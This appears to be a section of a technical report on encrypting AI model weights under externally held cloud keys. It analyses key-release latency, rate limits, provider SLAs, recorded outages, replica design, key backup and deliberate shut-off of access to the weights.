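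Thales concludes that adding a second server roughly doubles capacity, and that adding CPUs and memory increases it even more. The larger servers had twice the CPUs and four times the memory, so the test can't separate the effect of CPUs from that of memory.

The rates in the table are too high to use as operating targets because they allow up to 10% of operations to exceed the latency limit. At that 10% rate, loading 500 objects without a retry would be almost impossible. The results are also noisy. In the older test of two large servers, latency jumped to 324 ms at 559 operations per second, then fell to 141 ms at 588.

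The simulated users also put less load on the key manager than a real fleet would. Ten of them produced only 17 operations per second although each reply took about 12 ms, so they must have paused between requests. They also sent fewer requests when the key manager slowed down, whereas a thousand servers starting together could keep sending requests and retries, which would make the queue longer. The test client contacted the key manager directly and only wrapped keys, but loading a model involves unwrapping them through Google's KMS.

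### Loading the 2 TB checkpoint

A single server with a 100 gigabit per second connection takes 160 seconds to download the checkpoint's 500 objects of 4 GB each, 2 TB in total. If the server opens the objects one after another and each release takes 35 ms, it waits 17.5 seconds for keys, which adds 11% to the loading time. At 250 ms per release, just within AWS's limit, it waits 125 seconds.

Parallel requests remove most of this delay. With ten objects open at a time, the total wait falls to 1.75 seconds at 35 ms or 12.5 seconds at 250 ms, and most of it overlaps with the download because some objects arrive while others wait for their keys. On a slower connection of 10 gigabits per second, the download takes almost 27 minutes, so the wait for keys is barely noticeable even when the requests run one after another.

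The whole fleet has a different problem. If 1,000 servers each read all 500 objects, they need 500,000 releases, and at 1,800 per second these take about 278 seconds. That is longer than the 160-second download, assuming that the storage service can supply every server at full speed. More parallel requests don't help here. With a delay of 35 ms, it takes only 63 requests in progress at any moment to reach AWS's limit:

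$$1{,}800 \times 0.035 = 63.$$

The fleet would exceed the limit even if each server opened one object at a time. A server would need 0.32 seconds to download an object and 0.035 seconds to get its key, so 1,000 servers would send about 2,800 requests a second. On the slower connections, they would send about 310 a second, which is well within AWS's limit but three times Google's default limit.

The next table shows how long the releases alone would take. For Google, it assumes one request to the key service for each read or disk attachment, which Google doesn't guarantee.

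| How the fleet gets the weights | Releases | At 1,800 per second (AWS) | At 100 per second (Google's default) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each server downloads every object in pieces of 100 MB | 20,000,000 | 3 hours 5 minutes | 2.3 days |
| Each server downloads every object whole | 500,000 | 4 minutes 38 seconds | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| Each server attaches an encrypted disk | 1,000 | 0.6 seconds | 10 seconds |
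| One server downloads the objects and passes them to the others | 500 | 0.3 seconds | 5 seconds |

Engineers could easily make the mistake in the first row, because they often split large downloads into pieces to speed them up. If each piece needs its own release, the releases take 40 times as long.

Real fleets would need fewer releases than the second row shows, because operators split large models across servers. If each server has eight accelerators with 80 GB of memory each, four servers can hold one copy of the model, and the fleet holds 250 copies. If each server reads its own quarter of the objects, the fleet needs 125,000 releases, which take 69 seconds at AWS's limit. But each server's download time also falls by a factor of four, to 40 seconds, so the releases still take about 1.7 times as long as the download.

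The developer has several ways to reduce the delay:

- It can use fewer, larger objects. Fifty objects of 40 GB would need 50,000 releases for the full fleet, or 28 seconds at AWS's limit. Each entry in the record would then cover more of the model.
- It can divide the objects among several external key stores. AWS allows up to ten custom key stores per account and region, each with its own limit. Two would cut 278 seconds to 139, if the key managers behind them could handle 3,600 requests per second.
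- It can start the servers in groups, which avoids a rush of rejected requests but not the total wait.
- It can encrypt the checkpoint in its own software with a single data key, so that each server needs one release instead of 500.

S3's bucket keys would also reduce the number of releases, but they would lose the separate entries that make the record useful. The single data key has a similar drawback, since a thief who obtained it could decrypt the whole checkpoint after one release. A single key works best on attested machines, where the developer has evidence about what the software does with it.

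If the developer builds its own exchange between attested machines and its key service, the requests don't pass through the provider's KMS. So the provider's time and rate limits don't apply, and the developer can decide how long a server should wait.

### Which work has to wait for a key

Users of a model that is already running don't notice any of this, because the weights are already in memory. A 250 ms key release doesn't add 250 ms to any answer, including the first.

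The delay matters when servers load the model. Restarting the whole fleet is the worst case, but adding servers during a surge in demand can be just as urgent. If fifty servers are added and each reads the full checkpoint, they need 25,000 releases, which take 14 seconds at AWS's limit. At Google's default limit, the releases take more than four minutes, which is longer than the download and may be too slow to help with a short surge.

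Restoring a training run requires more data but often fewer releases. The saved state includes the optimizer's values, which the training algorithm uses to update the weights. These values can take up several times as much space as the weights. Suppose the state fills 3,000 objects of 4 GB and each of the 1,000 training servers reads only its own share. The releases then take 1.7 seconds at AWS's limit and 30 seconds at Google's default. All the servers are idle in the meantime, so the 30-second delay wastes about eight server-hours. This is a small loss for a run that fails once a day.

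Saving that state requires the same number of wrapping operations, because each new object needs its own data key. If the software first copies the state to local memory and uploads it in the background, training can continue while the key service wraps the keys. A timeout is a bigger problem than the delay, because one failed upload among 3,000 leaves the checkpoint incomplete. The software should retry that object and keep the previous checkpoint until the new one is complete.

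Some services make users wait for a key. A developer may offer thousands of customised versions of a model, each stored as a small encrypted file of adjustments that a server loads when a customer first requests that version. The first answer must then wait for the key to be released, and if the key request times out, the customer gets an error or the uncustomised model. Keeping the popular files in memory avoids most of these waits.

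## Outages, lost keys and deliberate shut-off

When the key service is slow, some reads fail and then succeed on a retry. When it goes down, nobody can open the stored weights until it returns. If the developer permanently loses the external key, the stored weights are lost as well. The developer can also use this dependence to cut off access to the weights without asking the provider.

An outage stops new servers from loading the model and training runs from saving or restoring checkpoints, but it doesn't interrupt a model that is already in memory. In AWS's example, a server that needs an encrypted disk fails to launch if the key service can't decrypt the disk's data key.

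### What the providers promise

In a service-level agreement, a provider promises that a service will work for a certain share of each month and offers a credit against later bills if it doesn't. The provider promises less when the key is outside its control.

| Provider | Promise for keys that the provider holds | Promise for external keys |
|---|---|---|
| AWS | 99.999% in each region | None |
| Google | 99.99% for requests from Google's services | 99.9%, for Google's part only |
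| Azure | Managed HSM's own agreement | The same agreement, up to the point where Managed HSM calls the developer's proxy |

AWS's *Key Management Service (KMS) Service Level Agreement* (2022) excludes any problem that results from using an external key store. AWS also excludes external keys from the availability agreements of all other services that use them. It isn't clear whether a developer could still claim for a storage fault unrelated to the key, so this is worth settling in the contract.

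Google Cloud's uptime commitment, the *Cloud External Key Manager Service Level Agreement (SLA)*, excludes faults in the customer's or another company's equipment. When Google can't get an answer from the developer's key manager, it may return an error code that doesn't count towards downtime. Downtime starts only when more than 10% of requests fail for at least five minutes. A day on which 5% of releases failed would therefore not breach the agreement, but a server that had to open 500 objects without retries would almost certainly fail to load the model.

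For keys that Google holds itself, Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service and Cloud HSM Service Level Agreement (SLA)* defines downtime the same way but sets the higher target.

In any case, the credits from AWS or Google would not cover even an hour of idle accelerators. AWS credits between 10% and 100% of the month's KMS charges in the affected region, depending on how far availability fell, and Google credits at most half the month's bill for its external key service.

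### Two links in a chain

If a read needs both the cloud and the key service, and their outages are independent, their availabilities multiply. A cloud that works 99.99% of the time, combined with a key service that works 99.9% of the time, gives

$$0.9999 \times 0.999 \approx 0.9989.$$

The combined availability is 99.89%, or about 47 minutes of outage in 30 days, compared with about four minutes for the cloud alone. If Google's connection to external keys only just met its 99.9% target, this third point of failure would raise the total to about 91 minutes.

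These are averages. A key service with 99.9% availability could work perfectly for eleven months and then fail for almost nine hours.

A second copy of the key service, or replica, seems to solve the problem. If each replica fails 0.1% of the time and the failures are independent, both are down together for one millionth of the time:

$$0.001^2 \times 2{,}592{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 2.6 \text{ seconds in 30 days}.$$

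Real replicas share software, settings, suppliers and administrators, so they often fail for the same reason. Let *u* be the share of time for which one replica is down, and β the fraction of that downtime that comes from causes affecting both. The time for which both are down is then roughly

$$U = \beta u + \big((1-\beta)u\big)^2.$$

If *u* is 0.1% and only a tenth of the downtime has a shared cause, both replicas are down for about 4 minutes and 21 seconds in 30 days. This is 100 times as long as if the replicas failed independently, and nearly all of it comes from the shared causes. Removing those causes therefore improves availability more than adding a third replica would.

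The failure of one replica can also bring down the other. In Thales' newer tests, two large servers together handled 868 operations per second within Google's time limit, but one alone handled only 405. Two servers could therefore handle a fleet that sends 600 requests per second, but if one failed, the fleet would overload the remaining server.

### Outages on record

The clearest example of a shared cause is an outage of Fortanix's hosted key manager. According to the company's status updates, reproduced in Pingoru's *Fortanix SaaS incident* (2024), Fortanix first reported a problem at 01:20 UTC on 21 May 2024 and traced it to one of its suppliers. It did not restore limited access in all five of its regions (the Americas, the EU, the UK, Australia and Asia-Pacific) until 11:59, more than ten and a half hours later. Keyfactor told its own customers in its *Service outage announcement* that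 the service was "inaccessible globally". A developer with replicas in two of Fortanix's regions would probably have lost both. The outage also lasted longer than a 99.9% uptime target allows in a year.

Later incidents were smaller:

- In July 2024, a faulty network device at a supplier disrupted the service in the Americas. Fortanix (2024) sent traffic around the fault and warned of extra latency, which can itself cause timeouts.
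- In April 2026, according to Fortanix's *DSM Saas* (2026), error rates rose for ten minutes in Frankfurt.
- In June 2026, an incident at a Paris data centre lasted about 12 hours. IsDown's *DSM SaaS* (2026) classes it as minor.
- On 9 November 2026, an unstable network link caused problems for just under an hour, according to Fortanix.

Totals from websites that collect outage notices are misleading. Pingoru's *Fortanix SaaS Outage History* counts 1,548 hours of downtime in two years, but it measures how long each notice stayed open. It lists the ten-minute incident in Frankfurt as one day and 17 hours. These incidents also don't show that Fortanix is less reliable than its competitors or a developer's own key service. Fortanix publishes its failures, which developers usually don't do for their internal systems.

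The provider's side of the connection can also fail. In July 2025, a mistake during planned maintenance disrupted many Google services in one US region for up to 1 hour and 37 minutes, and Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists the external key service among those affected. Google Cloud's *Incident affecting Operations, Cloud Monitoring, Cloud External Key Manager* (2021) describes an earlier, less damaging fault that prevented projects from creating their first external key for almost ten hours. Projects that already had external keys could still use them.

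Cloud outages can also increase demand for keys while the network is unreliable. On 20 October 2026, a zone in Google's europe-west2 region lost power. Google Cloud reports that moving the affected work to healthy zones caused delays and errors across the region. A developer whose model was running in the failed zone would have to load it on replacement servers, so its key requests would peak during those delays and errors.

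A fourth kind of failure occurs when a network change blocks access to working keys. In August 2025, the database company MongoDB added new network addresses to the system that manages its customers' databases, a change it had announced six weeks earlier. Some customers kept their encryption keys in Azure vaults that still accepted requests only from the old addresses. MongoDB's software checked every 15 minutes that it could use each key. According to MongoDB's *Issue with Azure clusters with KeyVault enabled* (2025), the software wrongly treated the blocked requests as deliberate revocation and shut the databases down. The incident lasted 2 hours and 14 minutes.

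Those keys were in Microsoft's cloud, not in an external key service, but a developer whose firewall admits only known addresses runs the same risk whenever the provider changes those addresses. The developer's own software should also treat "no answer" differently from "access refused", because otherwise a network fault could shut down servers that were running normally.

### Google's recommended design

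Google Cloud calls external keys an "explicit risk tradeoff" between reliability and data protection. To reduce the risk, it recommends at least two replicas in separate failure domains, so that a single fault, such as the loss of a power feed, shouldn't affect both. Each replica should have at least three machines, so that it can keep working if one fails while another is down for an update. For keys in a multi-region location, Google recommends two replicas in each of at least two places, or at least 12 machines in all.

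A developer with clusters on three continents needs more machines. The cloud provider waits only briefly for the external key manager to reply, so each cluster needs replicas of it nearby. With two replicas per cluster and three machines per replica, the developer needs 18 machines, perhaps with HSMs behind them. The developer could give each region's copy of the weights its own external key, so that a lost or stolen key would affect only one copy.

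Google Cloud has to reach externally held keys in multi-region locations over the internet. It warns that if work moves to another data centre within such a location, requests to the key service may come from farther away and time out more often. A key service that passes every test in normal conditions can therefore fail in the kind of emergency for which the developer chose several regions.

Much of Google's advice is about changing the system safely, because a bad setting can spread to every replica in seconds. It recommends that administrators change one replica at a time, under supervision, with a tested way to undo each change. New data should go to a small part of the system first and then spread as slowly as security allows. Google also suggests showing administrators how many recent requests a new policy would have rejected. The release record contains the data for this check, so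 a developer could find out how much of the fleet a rule would have blocked before applying it.

Fortanix's emergency maintenance in early November 2026 shows how hard it is to keep changes in different regions from overlapping. Fortanix mostly staggered the work across all five regions, but on 4 November it started in Asia-Pacific before it had finished in Australia. It expected no effect on operations.

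Health checks should follow the same path as real requests. A server can answer a simple network test while its HSM is unreachable, so a useful check would unwrap a test key and write a log entry. If a key service must write a log entry before it releases a key, a log failure will stop it from releasing keys. A central log shared by both replicas is therefore a single point of failure. Each replica should keep its own append-only log, and the developer should combine the logs afterwards and check that none is missing before treating the record as complete.

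An external key manager also needs staff who can respond to failures at night. Google recommends measuring how long staff take to detect and repair each failure. It adds that customers need a support contract with the key manager's vendor, since Google's support staff can't fix another company's system. By contrast, AWS designs its own KMS for no planned downtime and isolates each region from failures in the others. A developer that moves its key outside the cloud has to do that work itself or pay a vendor to do it.

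### Losing the key for good

Neither Google nor AWS can recover data after a customer loses the external key. Keeping a safe copy of that key doesn't guarantee recovery at AWS, because the developer also needs the internal key. If the developer deletes its registration of the external key in KMS, registering the same key again won't make the data readable. The deletion takes effect only after AWS's usual waiting period, during which the developer can cancel it.

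Google's coordinated keys carry a similar risk. When an administrator destroys a key version in Google's KMS and the waiting period ends, Google destroys its own part of the key and sends the external key manager a request to destroy the rest. Once Google's part is gone, the data is unreadable, even if the external key manager still has its part.

Decrypting double-encrypted weights therefore requires the provider as well as the developer. If a dispute or a mistake permanently closed the developer's cloud account, the developer couldn't decrypt the weights stored there, even if it still held the external key. A developer should keep another copy of its most important checkpoints with a different provider or on its own premises, encrypted under a different key.

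A developer that loses the external key may still be able to recover a model that is in service. The weights are still in the running servers' memory, and the developer can save them under a new key if its software allows this and it acts before the servers restart. This method couldn't recover a model that isn't running or the optimizer state from a paused training run.

The usual protection is a backup of the external key. Google recommends keeping copies in several physical locations, backing up valuable keys offline, and delaying deletions long enough to correct a mistake. Fortanix lets customers require several administrators to approve a deletion and can keep it reversible for a set period. As a last resort, a customer can restore the whole key manager from an earlier backup, but this loses everything created since then, which could include new keys and recent log entries. This is another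 reason to copy the release record elsewhere as soon as the key service writes it.

Every backup of the key also gives a thief another way to get it and use it without adding to the release record. Double encryption limits the damage from a stolen key at AWS and Google, but apparently not at Azure.

Splitting the key into shares reduces this danger. The next table assumes that each storage place has a 5% chance of losing what it holds and a 1% chance of leaking it, and that these events are independent.

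| Backup | Chance of losing the key | Chance that a thief gets the key |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 1% |
| Three full copies | 0.01% | 3% |
| Five shares, any three of which restore the key | 0.1% | 0.001% |

Full copies of a key protect best against accidental loss, but they triple the risk of theft. Splitting the key into shares reduces both risks, but recovery is slower because three people have to combine their shares. Microsoft uses a similar method for recovering a Managed HSM. Customers protect the recovery data with several private keys that they keep offline, and neither Microsoft nor any one employee can recover the HSM alone.

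### Shutting off access on purpose

AWS describes the proxy as "effectively a kill switch you control". The developer can switch it off, but this blocks every system whose keys depend on it. If each checkpoint has its own external key, the developer can disable only the key for the stolen or dangerous model and keep the rest of the business running.

A developer can also disable a provider-held key, but this works only if the provider's software enforces it. With an external key, the developer's own machines reject requests to use the key. An intruder who controls the provider's systems can't reverse that, and neither can an official who has the provider's cooperation.

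The effect depends on how far each copy of the weights has got:

| What someone is using | What happens after the shut-off |
|---|---|
| Objects that each need a fresh key release | New reads fail almost at once |
| Objects under a shared S3 bucket key | Reads continue for a few minutes |
| A service that caches data keys | Reads continue for between 5 minutes and 24 hours, depending on the service |
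| An attached disk | The server can read it until someone detaches it |
| A model in memory | It runs until someone stops it |
| A thief's copy of the encrypted objects and wrapped data keys | It stays unreadable while the key service refuses to help |
| A thief's copy of the plain data keys or weights | The thief keeps it |

An attached disk is the easiest case to overlook because, as AWS explains, losing access to the key causes no failure until someone next tries to attach the disk. A developer who wants to stop a model should therefore disable the external key first and then shut down the servers. If the developer shuts down the servers first, an intruder could start new ones and load the weights again before the key is disabled.

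Shut-off is most valuable against a thief who has copied the encrypted files but has not yet had their keys unwrapped. In the earlier example, a thief copied a checkpoint in March and waited until September to decrypt it. If the developer had moved its weights to a new external key in June and destroyed every copy of the old one, the stolen files would have been useless. AWS calls this crypto-shredding. It works only if the developer can find and destroy every backup of the old key, including any it deliberately stored in separate places.

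The shut-off switch also gives attackers a target. An attacker who takes control of the key service can refuse to release any keys and demand payment, and one who floods it with traffic can stop a fleet from starting. Requiring two people to approve a permanent deletion is sensible, but a temporary shut-off should need only one because the developer can undo it. Google's advice to roll out changes slowly needs an exception for shut-offs, or one replica might keep releasing keys after another had stopped.

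### Reused keys soften outages and delay revocation

Reusing data keys reduces the number of entries in the record, but it also helps a fleet survive an outage. Suppose a service keeps each data key for a time *C* and fetched its current keys at evenly spread moments. If the key service then stops, the share of those keys that still work after a time *t* is

$$1 - \frac{t}{C} \quad \text{for } t \le C.$$

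If keys are cached for 24 hours, only about 3% of them expire during a 47-minute outage and most reads continue, whereas keys cached for five minutes all expire within the first five minutes.

The same formula applies to deliberate revocation, because the cache works the same way whether the key service has crashed or the developer has switched it off. Twelve hours after a shut-off, half the keys in the 24-hour cache would still work. With the five-minute cache, all keys would stop working within five minutes.

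No setting gives both long protection from outages and quick revocation. If the developer's own software caches the keys, the developer can choose *C* and can also command the software to erase them. That command helps against a stolen employee account, but not against an intruder who controls the server and can ignore it. If the provider runs the service, the developer has to accept the provider's value of *C* or choose a different service.

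### Who should accept the risk

Outages are one reason AWS and Microsoft advise most customers against external keys. AWS's launch announcement quotes a product manager who worked on the feature: "you are running your own tunnel to oxygen through a very fragile path". Where a rule requires external keys, AWS recommends using them for as little data as the rule allows. Microsoft argues that keys in Managed HSM offer better availability with less work.

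Google's marketing is more favorable to external keys. Chuvakin and Lee (2021), in *Whitepaper*, present them as a way to use Google's cloud "while trusting us less", and quote the argument that a provider's rogue employee can't reach keys that the provider doesn't have. But in its technical documentation, Google gives advice closer to that of its competitors. It suggests keeping the key in its own KMS or HSMs for applications that can't tolerate unreliable connections.

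Regulated users have a different reason to accept occasional outages, since their alternative to an external key may be not using the cloud at all. T-Systems, a subsidiary of Deutsche Telekom, holds keys in its EU data centres for AWS customers and aims the service at European organisations with sensitive workloads. Martin Hignett of ITONICS, a software company that took part in a trial of the service, called the results positive. However, T-Systems was promoting its own product, and a successful trial is weak evidence of availability over several years.

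No such rule appears to require an AI developer to use external keys, so the developer has to justify the risk by the evidence and control it gains. Users may not notice a short outage at the key service, because a fleet needs keys mainly when it loads a model, whereas a bank's database may need them throughout the day.

AWS's advice to protect only the most critical data is harder to follow. The developer can leave logs and public datasets under ordinary keys, but a checkpoint saved an hour before training ends is worth nearly as much to a thief as the finished model. The external key therefore has to cover checkpoints too, so the training run depends on the key service each time it saves one.
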